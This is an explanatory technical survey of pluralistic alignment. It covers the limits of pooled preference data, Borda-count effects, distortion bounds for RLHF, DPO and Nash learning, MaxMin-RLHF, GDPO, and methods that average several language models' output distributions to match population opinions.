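Giving less weight to intense preferences is sometimes an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note the known problem that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count. An annotator who wants one reply to win can mark down its strongest rival in every comparison, whatever they think of it.

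### Why a better algorithm can't recover the average

Suppose one person in five prefers reply *a* to reply *b* by a reward gap of 4 and chooses *a* 98% of the time. The other four in five prefer *b* by 0.49 and choose *a* 38% of the time. Across the whole population, *a* wins half of the comparisons, even though its average reward is 0.41 higher than *b*'s.

Swapping the two names gives a second population in which b has the higher average reward, but a still wins exactly half of the comparisons. The two populations produce identical anonymous data, so any method, however much data it has, must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

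Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this impossibility for people who always choose the reply they like better. Shirali and colleagues proved it for any model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards, which includes Bradley–Terry. In one of their proofs, they multiply everyone's rewards by 100 and add enough indifferent people to keep the average the same. The comparisons then look almost like coin flips, whichever reply has the higher average.

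The two rankings sometimes agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons give the right order if people's departures from the average reward are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This might be true when people disagree mostly because of individual quirks. It isn't true in the Pell Grant case, where students disagree much more about one kind of reply than about the others.

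### The choice of alternatives can change the winner

Unlike average reward, Borda count depends on which replies a developer shows annotators. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups and two replies. The first group gives the replies rewards of 6 and 1, and the second gives them 3 and 9. The second reply has the higher average and narrowly wins a direct comparison. Then the developer adds a third reply, to which both groups give a reward of 2. The first reply beats the third 86% of the time, but the second beats it only 63% of the time, because the first group prefers the third reply to the second. The first reply now has the higher Borda count, although neither group has changed its rewards for the original two.

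They looked for this effect in real opinions, using a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They split the respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party, inferred each group's rewards from its answer shares, and calculated how often each answer would win a comparison. When all the answers were equally likely to appear in a comparison, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the probability from some answers to others changed the Borda winner.

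They repeated the analysis on 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking on 306 of them (20%) and the top answer on 136 (9%). For half of the questions where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the probability was enough to change it.

These results are calculated; no respondent compared two answers, and no model was trained on the results. Shirali and colleagues also found that Borda count and average reward agreed on most questions, possibly because the parties answered many of them similarly. Pooling is therefore a reasonable shortcut on topics where groups mostly agree, but it is riskier on the divisive topics that motivate pluralistic alignment.

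### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short of the best average reward. They scale each person's rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that a person prefers reply a to reply b with probability sigmoid(k × (r(a) − r(b))). The larger k is, the more reliably people choose the reply they like better. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means users could end up with half the average reward that was possible.

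If each person supplies one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

This is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.53 for k = 5 and 5.00 for k = 10. More reliable annotators make the problem worse because someone who almost always picks their favourite gives the same answer whether they care a little or a lot, so their choices carry less information about how strong their preferences are.

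Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, fits a reward model and then trains the language model to score well on it. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO do worse than this bound. If the model can move any distance from the reference model, their distortion is at least about k when k is large, and never more than the square of the bound. If the model has to stay close to the reference model, their distortion can grow exponentially with k.

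Suppose k is 10 and there are three possible answers. Nearly everyone gives A a reward of 0.1, B a reward of 0, and C a reward of 1. One person in 5,000 gives B a reward of 1 and both A and C a reward of 0. A's average reward is about 500 times B's. But the majority almost always chooses C over either A or B, so the few people who prefer B are enough to make B beat C slightly more often than A does. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, B gets a higher fitted reward than A. If the reference model also almost never writes C, training mostly changes the balance between A and B, in favour of B.

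This case is contrived because, with these numbers, C has to appear in the dataset more than 20,000 times as often as A or B. Developers often collect comparisons between the reference model's own replies, which would prevent such a mismatch. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how badly RLHF can perform with comparisons of this kind.

They also show that an existing alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a limit on straying. It looks for an output distribution that no other permitted distribution beats in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting a reward to each response. But it can't recover information that the comparisons don't contain. In the example with the three summaries, medium beats short and long 50.3% of the time each, so a model trained with Nash learning and no limit on straying would always write medium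 summaries.

### What the remedies need to know about annotators

The least demanding method needs no information about annotators, but it only detects disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. A developer who sees such a drop knows that the data combine conflicting standards.

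The range of possible scores for each reply can also be used to make a system more cautious. In a test on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher than a safe one 25% of the time. Using a score near the bottom of each reply's range cut this to 13% in the best version, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

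To correct the ranking itself, a developer needs to know at least which comparisons came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled win rate as

sigmoid(m) + ½ × sigmoid″(m) × V,

where m is the average reward gap between two responses, V is the variance of that gap across people, and sigmoid″ is the second derivative. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term, so when people disagree it underestimates how strong the average preference is. The second term corrects for this, but single anonymous comparisons can't reveal V. If a pair of replies splits people evenly, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each reply. Asking each person twice would settle it, because indifferent people would contradict themselves half the time and people with strong preferences almost never would.

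In practice, the researchers train an extra model on pairs of comparisons by the same person and use it to estimate V. In a simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured the answers the middle type liked best, although the other two types' favourites had a higher average reward. The corrected version moved towards those favourites. The researchers didn't test the correction on a language model.

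With feedback from every type of user on every pair of responses, a developer can recover the average reward exactly, by keeping only the comparisons on which all types agree. The chance that everyone picks a is the product of their separate chances, and multiplying Bradley–Terry probabilities adds up the reward gaps. Among unanimous comparisons, with n types,

P(a wins) = sigmoid(n × average reward gap).

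In the summaries example, all three groups choose medium over long 2.5% of the time and long over medium 6.9% of the time. Medium therefore wins 27% of the unanimous comparisons and correctly ranks behind long. But the method discards the other 91% of the comparisons, where the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, this loss is unavoidable for any method that trains the language model directly on such comparisons and is guaranteed to find the best model eventually.

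An experiment tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on comparisons relabelled by three invented types of user, who liked long, short or medium-length text. DPO's ranking agreed with the true average reward on 67.4% of test pairs when it trained on anonymous labels, and on 71.7% when it trained on unanimous ones. The experiment redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so both models trained on the same number of examples. It therefore shows the benefit of unanimous data without the main drawback, which is losing the examples on which users disagree.

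They consider it more practical to fit a separate reward model for each type of annotator, average the rewards, and relabel the data using that average. This uses every comparison but requires a type label for each annotator and more training and storage. Training on the average reward is, in theory, equivalent to multiplying the output distributions of separately tuned models, as a later section explains.

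All these methods still give everyone the same output distribution. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, remove that restriction by assuming that the system knows each user's groups both in training and in use. If groups don't overlap, running Nash learning on each one is enough. If they overlap, someone such as a Catholic nurse can belong to two groups but receive only one answer, and training separately for every combination of K groups could mean solving 2^K problems. Their algorithm uses one comparison per person to learn a single policy that meets the optimal distortion bound for all the groups at once. The number of people it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

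One test of the algorithm used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning on the whole population. Both losses are much smaller than the worst-case theory allows. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than training a language model, whose possible replies are practically unlimited.

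### Protecting the worst-off group

Maximising the average reward can leave one group badly served if others gain enough. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the model to maximise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest reward, minus the usual penalty for straying from the reference model. The principle comes from egalitarian theories of social choice, in which a society is judged by how its worst-off members fare.

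MaxMin-RLHF doesn't require group labels, but it does require the number of groups to look for and a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then refits each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Finally, it trains the language model, at each step finding the group with the lowest reward and updating the model to raise that group's reward.

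They simulated annotators from two groups with GPT-4 and first measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once one group was twice as large as the other, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices slightly worse than a coin flip. But the clustering step sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds.

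The evidence for the finished language model is weaker. On the same pair of groups, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin model's replies to the untuned model's in 57.5% of comparisons when judging for one group and 60.0% for the other. The rates for a single-reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture were 55.1% and 45.1%. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering users from equally large groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single-reward model trained on a balanced mixture, whose rates were 56.0% and 52.0%. On their two other datasets, MaxMin's lead over the balanced model was between 0.8 and 2.9 points. With only 50 test prompts, differences that small could easily be chance.

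Shirali and colleagues object to the principle itself. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 10 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change that group's choices, so a sound way to combine the groups' rewards should rank responses the same way after the addition. They prove that, under mild conditions, only affine combinations (weighted sums plus a constant) meet this requirement.

Suppose reply a has rewards of 3 and 1 for two groups, and reply b has 2 and 2. The worst-off group gets 1 from a and 2 from b, so MaxMin picks b. Adding 10 to the second group's rewards changes the minimum to 3 for a and 2 for b, so MaxMin then picks a. The original and shifted rewards fit the comparisons equally well. The two replies have the same average reward both before and after the addition.

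A defender of MaxMin can reply that the developer should fix a zero point for each group, for example by measuring the group's gain over the reference model or its shortfall from the best model for that group alone. The arbitrary constants then cancel. Choosing the zero point is a value judgment, because measuring gains treats the reference model as a fair starting point. But averaging also involves a judgment, because it compares the size of one group's reward gaps with another's, and under Bradley–Terry those sizes depend on how consistently people choose. The proof also doesn't require equal weights, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more. Their objection is decisive against taking the minimum of raw fitted rewards, whose zero points are arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out putting the worst-off group first.

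Another reply is to collect ratings and assume that everyone uses the same scale. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind had already done this in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), one of the first attempts to serve people who disagree. They asked small groups of people in the UK to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, then drafted statements that the group might endorse, and the participants rated each statement for quality and for how much they agreed with it.

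Fine-tuning played a smaller part in this system than the paper's title suggests. The researchers tuned Chinchilla only on statements that people rated high in quality, and ignored how much people agreed with them so that the drafts would still take different positions. A separate reward model predicted how much a person would agree with a statement, given that person's written opinion. For each question, the tuned model wrote 16 drafts, the reward model scored them for every participant, and a formula combined the scores to pick the winner. The formula could use the average score, the lowest score, or something in between.

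Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of a prompted model more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left someone's opinion out of the input, that person was more likely to disagree with the result. Shirali and colleagues disagree with the defenders of MaxMin about whether to maximise the average or the lowest score, but for these statements, which were designed to find common ground, the choice made no reliable difference to either average or minimum agreement.

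Later methods such as MaxMin-RLHF moved the group's welfare into the training objective. The trained model doesn't need its users' written opinions or several drafts for every answer, but it can't adapt to a new group as the DeepMind system could.

### Keeping a spread of views

Average reward and MaxMin both favor the responses that serve people best, and with a small β, training on either can produce a model that gives very few different responses. A developer who wants the model's answers to vary as the population's do needs a different objective. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO).

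A model trained with GDPO first produces a marker for an opinion, such as "very bad job", and then writes a reply that expresses it. One part of the loss compares the probabilities of the markers with the shares of people who hold each opinion. The other part is ordinary DPO, but it compares replies given a particular opinion. Feedback from someone who approves of a policy and someone who disapproves therefore no longer raises and lowers the same probability. However, every training reply needs an opinion label, and the developer has to supply the target shares.

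Yao and colleagues built training dialogues from three countries' answers in GlobalOpinionQA and tuned a separate model for each country. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between Pythia 2.8B's answers and the country's real answers, where lower is better. DPO and GDPO both started from a model already trained to imitate the sample replies.

| Country | Imitation only | Then DPO | Then GDPO |
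|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO more than doubled the distance in every country, while GDPO reduced it by between a third and almost a half. The methods ranked the same way on the smaller GPT-2 Large. In separate tests of the two parts of GDPO's loss, the part that matches opinion shares accounted for the improvement, while the DPO part did little to bring the distributions closer, even with the opinion fixed.

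Yao and colleagues also tracked how strongly DPO favoured the chosen reply over the rejected one. During training, this margin rose for the most common opinions, while for the least common ones it was negative and kept falling, so the model was moving towards the majority. A growing distance alone would not show this, because the distance can also grow when a model favours the wrong opinion without its range of answers narrowing.

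Simple arithmetic predicts this drift. Suppose people split 70–30 between two answers, and a model has learned to give them in those proportions. Training it with DPO on the same people's comparisons then adds the majority's advantage a second time. The model ends up giving the majority answer 84% of the time with β = 1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1.

Two other studies found a similar pattern in larger models. Sorensen and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Gemma moved further from US opinion after alignment, and Cao and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3 matched survey answers better than the Instruct version did. Alignment combines several kinds of training, so these comparisons can't show which kind caused the difference. Yao and colleagues isolated the DPO step, but only in two small models that were already old at the time. Together, the results are good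 evidence that standard preference training narrows a model's range of opinion, but they don't show by how much in the models people use in late 2026.

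## Averaging the output distributions of several models

Training one model on everyone's preferences tends to squeeze out the less common answers. A developer can avoid this by leaving each group's model as it is and combining the models only when someone asks a question. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum of their output distributions,

p(y|x) = w₁ × p₁(y|x) + w₂ × p₂(y|x) + … + wₙ × pₙ(y|x),

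where pᵢ(y|x) is the probability that group i's model gives answer y to prompt x. The group weights wᵢ can't be negative, and they sum to one. Statisticians call this rule a linear opinion pool. It is much older than language models. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to 1961, or even to the mathematician Laplace.

### A random choice between models

Averaging is equivalent to picking one group at random, with probability wᵢ for group i, and sampling the answer from that group's model. In the earlier example, flipping a coin to choose between the nurses' model and the managers' model produces "yes" 60% of the time, the same as the weighted sum.

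A random survey respondent likewise belongs to group i with probability equal to the group's share of the population, and then answers as members of that group do. So averaging the models' output distributions, with population shares as weights, can match the whole population's distribution of answers, provided each model matches its group. Training doesn't require trading one group's preferences off against another's.

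But averaging doesn't look for an answer that everyone could accept. Suppose a model tuned for drivers gives "raise the speed limit" a probability of 0.9 and "keep it" 0.1, while a model tuned for residents gives "lower it" 0.9 and "keep it" 0.1. With equal weights, the combined system answers "raise it" 45% of the time and "lower it" 45% of the time. Both groups might have accepted keeping the limit, but the probability of that answer stays at 10%. The two sides are represented equally across many replies, but most replies still favor one side. DeepMind's system for drafting consensus statements aimed instead to find statements that people with different views could accept.

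Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe averaging as coverage-seeking. They show that the weighted sum is the distribution p that minimises

w₁ × KL(p₁ ‖ p) + … + wₙ × KL(pₙ ‖ p).

Each divergence becomes very large if p gives almost no probability to an answer that one of the models often gives, so the best p gives some probability to all such answers. This p can be a good single distribution for people who disagree. On the earlier question about a strong economy and a good democracy, the equal-weight average of the American and Russian answers has a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.149 from the American answers and 0.168 from the Russian ones. This is close to the best possible, since no single distribution can have both distances below 0.156.

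Dietrich and List also report a theorem that, when there are at least three possible answers, weighted averages with fixed weights are the only combination rules with two properties. First, if all the models give the same distribution, the rule returns that distribution. Second, the combined probability of any answer or set of answers depends only on the probabilities the models give to that answer or set.

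The second property protects against a problem with pooled fine-tuning, where adding a third reply to a dataset can change which of two others has the higher Borda count. With averaging, splitting "no" into "not now" and "never" leaves the combined probability of "yes" unchanged, provided each model's probability of "yes" stays the same.

The main objection to averaging is that it ignores the evidence behind each opinion. Dietrich and List imagine several climate experts who each put the probability of some event at 0.9, based on different private evidence. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so their joint estimate should be above 0.9, but the average stays at 0.9. This is a serious flaw when the question has a correct answer and the sources have different evidence about it, but not when the aim is to match a population. If 90% of every group says "yes", then 90% of the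 population does, and a higher figure would be wrong.

### How Modular Pluralism averages

*Modular Pluralism*, the 2024 system mentioned in the first section, has three modes. In one, a large main model summarises comments from several smaller community models. In another, it picks the comment that best reflects a requested perspective. The third, which aims at distributional pluralism, uses averaging.

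1. The researchers start with six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They use low-rank adapters to tune three copies on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and three on social media with the same leanings. The training data are ordinary text, with no survey answers or comparisons.
2. When a question arrives, each of the six community models writes a comment on it.
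3. The main model, such as Llama 2 13B or ChatGPT, reads the question together with one comment and gives a probability for each answer option. It does this separately for each comment, which produces six distributions.
4. The system averages the six distributions, with weights that stand for the communities' shares of the population. The researchers' example is the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States.

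The main model produces all the distributions that are averaged, and the community models supply only text, not their own answer probabilities. If the main model strongly favours one answer, six different comments may hardly change its probabilities. A single comment also can't easily convey that a community is split 60–40. However, the main model can be a commercial one whose parameters are secret, as long as its owner reveals the probabilities of the answer options.

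The researchers checked how much the main model uses the comments, but only in the mode where it summarises all six at once. On average, the final reply reflected 51.2% of the comments: 57.7% of those from the social media models and 44.7% of those from the news models. In the averaging mode, the main model sees one comment at a time, so it may follow each one more closely.

The original tests compared the system's answers with national survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the two, so lower is better. "Aligned" models had received ordinary alignment training.

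| Method | Llama 2 13B, unaligned | Llama 2 13B, aligned | ChatGPT, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 0.329 | 0.322 | 0.435 |
| Prompt asking for diverse values | 0.317 | 0.337 | 0.390 |
| One comment, from the best-suited community model | 0.295 | 0.352 | 0.418 |
| Average over six comments | 0.274 | 0.286 | 0.316 |

Averaging did best in every column, and *Modular Pluralism* reports an average reduction of 14.9%. For the aligned Llama model, using a single comment gave a worse fit than using none, so the improvement must come from combining several comments.

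Some of that improvement may come from the averaging itself rather than from the communities' views. Aligned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer. If three comments lead the main model to give A a probability of 0.95 and the other three lead it to give B a probability of 0.95, the average is an even split, which is closer to most survey results than either extreme. Six arbitrary comments that led the model to favor different answers might have a similar effect. Testing such comments would show how much the communities' views contribute.

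The results for individual countries suggest that the choice of communities matters. The news and social media text was mostly American or Western, and the improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%). With the unaligned Llama model, the system was further from Nigerian answers (a distance of 0.296) than the main model alone (0.274). Weights based on population shares could not have fixed this, because no share of Nigerians corresponds to the audience of right-leaning American news.

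The researchers then trained community models on descriptions of Asian and African cultures. Adding the Asian model to the original six reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2%, and adding the African one reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Results for other countries stayed about as good. None of the existing models needed retraining, which is a practical advantage over pooled fine-tuning, where adding a group means training the shared model again.

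They also tested the system on MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas with two possible actions each. Its distance from the target was 16.1% lower than the strongest alternative's. But the researchers chose the target themselves: complete certainty in clear cases and an even split in ambiguous ones. The test therefore measures whether the system is uncertain at the right times, not whether it matches any population's views. All these results come from models that are now old. The section on measured results covers later tests of the system.

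### Averaging long replies

The system averages the models' output distributions once to answer a multiple-choice question. A reply of several sentences has many tokens, so the developer has to decide whether to average the distributions over whole replies or over each token in turn.

Averaging over whole replies is equivalent to picking one model at random and having it write the entire reply. Averaging token by token with fixed weights is equivalent to picking a model at random again for every token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this token-level equivalence in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*. Their software uses it to run one randomly chosen model per token instead of running every model and averaging, which makes it 1.78 to 2.68 times faster without changing the output distribution.

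Speed aside, choosing a model at random for each token is a poor way to represent groups that disagree. One group's model may begin a reply and another's may continue it, so that the reply takes a position and then argues against it. Switching models causes this problem only at the few points where the groups' views diverge. At most other points, any competent model would choose the same token, such as "hand" after "on the other".

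It is possible to average token by token and still get the distribution of whole replies, but the weights have to change as the reply grows. After the tokens y₁ to yₜ, model i's weight for the next token should be

new weight of model i = wᵢ × Pᵢ(y₁…yₜ | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ × Pⱼ(y₁…yₜ | x),

where Pᵢ(y₁…yₜ | x) is the probability that model i would have written those tokens. This is Bayes' rule. The text so far is evidence about which model the lottery picked, and a model that predicted the text well gains weight.

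Suppose two models have equal weights and begin their replies with "Yes" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The reply does begin with "Yes". The first model would now give a supporting reason with probability 0.95, and the second, which is more likely to continue "Yes, but", with probability 0.2. The weights after "Yes" should be

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

for the first model and 0.1 for the second. The probability of a supporting reason is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. With the weights fixed at one half, it is only 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575. A reply that has begun with "Yes" therefore fails to support that answer 42.5% of the time with fixed weights, compared with 12.5% when the weights are correct. If a supporting reason does follow, the first model's correct weight rises to almost 0.98, and from then on the reply is practically its own.

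Dietrich and List discuss the same problem in general terms. Averaging with fixed weights can give different results depending on whether people update on a shared piece of information before or after their opinions are pooled. Ideally, the order wouldn't matter. In the example, the information is that the reply began with "Yes". Averaging first and then updating gives 0.875, while updating each model first and then averaging gives 0.575.

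*DEMix Layers* (2021) describes a language model with eight interchangeable sets of layers, called experts, each trained on one kind of text, such as legal documents, medical papers or reviews. The researchers tested it on kinds of text it hadn't seen, including tweets and contracts. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In the largest version, the best single expert had a perplexity of 21.1 and a simple average of the eight had 20.1. Using Bayes' rule to reweight the experts by how well they had predicted the text so far reduced it to 18.7, and also using evidence from earlier passages reduced it to 17.1.

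This is good evidence that reweighting predicts text better than fixed weights do, although the text had nothing to do with groups' opinions. DEMix updated its weights on everything it had read, but a system that represents a population should update only on its own reply, not on the user's prompt. Otherwise, a user who writes like a conservative would move the weights towards the conservative model. That might be a reasonable way to personalise replies, but the replies would no longer match the population.

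For most purposes, a developer can skip the reweighting and let one randomly chosen model write the whole reply. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with one language model and several written descriptions of people. For each reply, the software draws a description and a sample of real human writing and puts both into the prompt. The news articles and the film and restaurant reviews generated this way resembled collections of human-written texts more closely than those from the strongest competing method, by 28% on one measure and 58% on another.

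The same choice arises in conversations. Suppose two equally large groups differ on a gun control policy and an abortion policy. Each policy has the support of 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and within each group a person's views on the two are unrelated. Across the population, 41% of people support both policies. A system that draws a new model for each question matches the population on each policy, supporting it half the time, but supports both only 25% of the time. Drawing one model for the whole conversation raises that to the correct 41%.

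### What a group weight means

A weight can stand for a group's share of the population, the accuracy of its model, or how much say the group ought to have. These often conflict. Suppose a hospital has nine nurses for every manager, and the nurses' model again gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 while the managers' model gives it 0.4. Weighting by population share gives "yes" a probability of 0.76. Weighting the two professions equally gives 0.6. If the managers' model has been more accurate and the developer gives it three times the weight of the nurses' model, the result is 0.5.

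Population shares are the right weights for distributional pluralism. They can come from a census or a survey, and using them doesn't require judging whose opinion is better. But they don't account for how much people care. If students who need a Pell Grant make up 5% of a chatbot's users, their model generates 5% of the replies, however important the grant is to them.

Weighting models by accuracy makes sense when a question has a correct answer. *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020) considers a person who moves part of the way towards an adviser's opinion. Under certain assumptions, the adviser's weight should equal the probability that the adviser would endorse a claim if it were true, minus the probability that the adviser would endorse it if it were false. An adviser who endorses 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones gets a weight of 0.5. This interpretation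 is harder to apply with several advisers, because the weights then contain hidden assumptions about how the advisers' opinions depend on one another, which a later section discusses. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz (2018) propose a different basis for the weights, each source's past success at prediction.

Chan and colleagues also point out a limit of weighting models by accuracy. If a system draws its replies at random from an average of the models' distributions, its expected share of correct replies is the weighted mean of the models' shares. With equal weights, models that are right 80% and 60% of the time give a system that is right 70% of the time, so it would be best to put all the weight on the better model. When Chan and colleagues combined pairs of different models on tasks such as writing database queries, existing methods that average token by token did worse than the two models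 did on average.

An average can still help if the system gives the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) average the stated probabilities of three language models that have debated an exam question. The researchers prefer this to a majority vote because a vote treats a model that is 60% sure like one that is 99% sure. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two models give A a probability of 0.51 while a third gives B 0.99. A vote picks A, but averaging picks B, with a probability of 0.66. The researchers weighted the models equally because learning better weights would need extra data, and giving confident models more weight made little difference.

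This argument doesn't carry over directly to groups. When a model represents a group's opinions, a probability of 0.99 means that nearly everyone in the group agrees. It doesn't mean that they are well informed or feel strongly.

Weights based on entitlement are a political choice. Dietrich and List distinguish pooling to find the truth, which favours competent sources, from pooling to represent people fairly, which may require giving everyone an equal say. They conclude that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. A country with two language communities might give each half the weight even if one is much smaller. This intentionally over-represents the smaller community's views, so the system will do worse on a test of how closely its outputs match the population's views.

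Each group's weight has to be the same for every answer to a question, because otherwise the combined probabilities may not add up to 1. For example, if the nurses have a weight of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", and the managers have the reverse, the combined probabilities are 0.76 and 0.56, which add up to 1.32. The weights can still change from one question to the next. Bui and colleagues use a small network that sets the weights by comparing the prompt with each description of a person. They note that critics may write more of the reviews of an art-house film, and casual viewers more of the reviews of an action film.

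That network learns its weights from real texts that aren't labeled by author. Calculating each text's probability under every combination of description and writing sample would take too much computing, so training uses only the combinations that currently have the most weight. It adjusts the weights to make the real texts more probable. The language model's own parameters don't change.

### Learning the weights from survey answers

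When survey answers are available, a developer can learn weights by regression. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, first use a language model to invent up to 300 people, called proxies, each with a profile of attributes such as political ideology or a tendency towards certain biases. The language model answers a survey's questions as each proxy. The software then adds more profiles of the kinds that have produced varied answers. If nearly all the proxies agree on a question, it looks for new attributes. This stage uses no real people's answers.

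The second stage chooses the weights. For question i and answer k, let r_ik be the share of real respondents who chose the answer, and let d_jik be 1 if proxy j chose it and 0 otherwise. The regression looks for weights that minimise

Σ (r_ik − Σⱼ wⱼ × d_jik)² + a penalty on the size of the weights,

where the outer sum runs over all the answers to all the training questions. A further penalty keeps each question's predicted shares adding up to about one. The penalty on size pushes many weights to exactly zero, so a fairly small panel of proxies remains.

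Wang and colleagues tested this on 14 Pew surveys from OpinionQA, keeping about 15% of the questions in each survey for testing. The mean squared error on those questions was 0.014, so the predicted share for an answer was typically off by about 12 percentage points. They also ran the same regression on two other sets of invented people. The error was 0.025 when they simply asked the language model for a diverse set of people, and 0.029 when they used profiles based on US census data.

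So realistic demographics helped less than a wide range of answers did. The weights mattered even more. On a survey about science, replacing the learned weights with equal ones raised the squared error from 0.0087 to 0.0332. Taking square roots, that is a rise from about 9 percentage points to 18.

These weights aren't population shares, even when a profile sounds like a real kind of person. If the language model makes its invented conservatives too extreme, the regression can give them less weight and some moderates more, and still predict the survey correctly. Wang and colleagues show that different panels can fit the same population equally well. In simulations where the population was made up of some of the proxies, the regression identified those proxies, including rare ones, as long as it had enough questions, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for real populations.

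In one experiment, researchers took proxies invented for the United States and learned new weights for them from some of Hong Kong's answers to the World Values Survey. The reweighted panel predicted Hong Kong's remaining answers better than proxies invented for Hong Kong did, apparently because the American proxies' answers were more varied. But the local proxies were more often the better predictors on the questions where Hong Kong and the United States differ most, which are the questions for which a developer would want a separate group.

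Wang and colleagues also compared their method with the survey model that Cao and colleagues had fine-tuned. Both predicted answers to political questions after learning from questions on other topics. The fine-tuned model had about 8,400 training examples from 46 countries, while the panels for the United States, Great Britain and Hong Kong had 172 to 185 each. On the scale where a perfect match scores 1, the panels scored 0.71 to 0.75 and the fine-tuned model 0.78. The panels identified the most popular answer more often, on 49–64% of questions compared with 43%. The two systems were built on different language models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of averaging. It does show that a few hundred survey questions can be enough for fairly accurate predictions when they are used only to set weights. The method still needs real answers from the target population, and Wang and colleagues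 claim only that it predicts answers to new questions within the same survey.

Learned averages can match the distribution of people's answers better than any of the models in them, although they can't produce a higher share of correct replies than the best model when the system draws replies at random. The match can improve because the models' errors can cancel, but only if some predictions are too high and others too low. If 60% of a group says "yes" and two models predict 90% and 30%, each is wrong by 30 percentage points, but their equal-weight average is exactly right. If the models predict 90% and 80%, no average of the two can go below 80%.

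Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, tested whether existing models are varied enough for this to work. Their paper is mainly a theory of markets in which each company offers a model that serves the company's own interests. They prove that competition can give a user nearly everything a perfectly aligned model would, if some weighted combination of the companies' goals comes close to the user's. To check whether such combinations exist, they ran a survey experiment using OpinionQA's records of individual Americans' answers and the answer distributions of nine language models.

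For each of 50 randomly chosen people per survey, the researchers used some of the person's answers to learn a weight for each model, then predicted the rest. They tried every subset of the nine models. The best combination with non-negative weights consistently had a lower squared error than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

The weights in that combination didn't have to sum to one, so it wasn't always an average in the sense used here. If all the models are overconfident, for example, weights that sum to 0.8 reduce the error by shrinking every prediction, but the result isn't a distribution that a system could draw an answer from. Collina and colleagues also tried requiring the weights to sum to one, which usually did about as well or somewhat worse.

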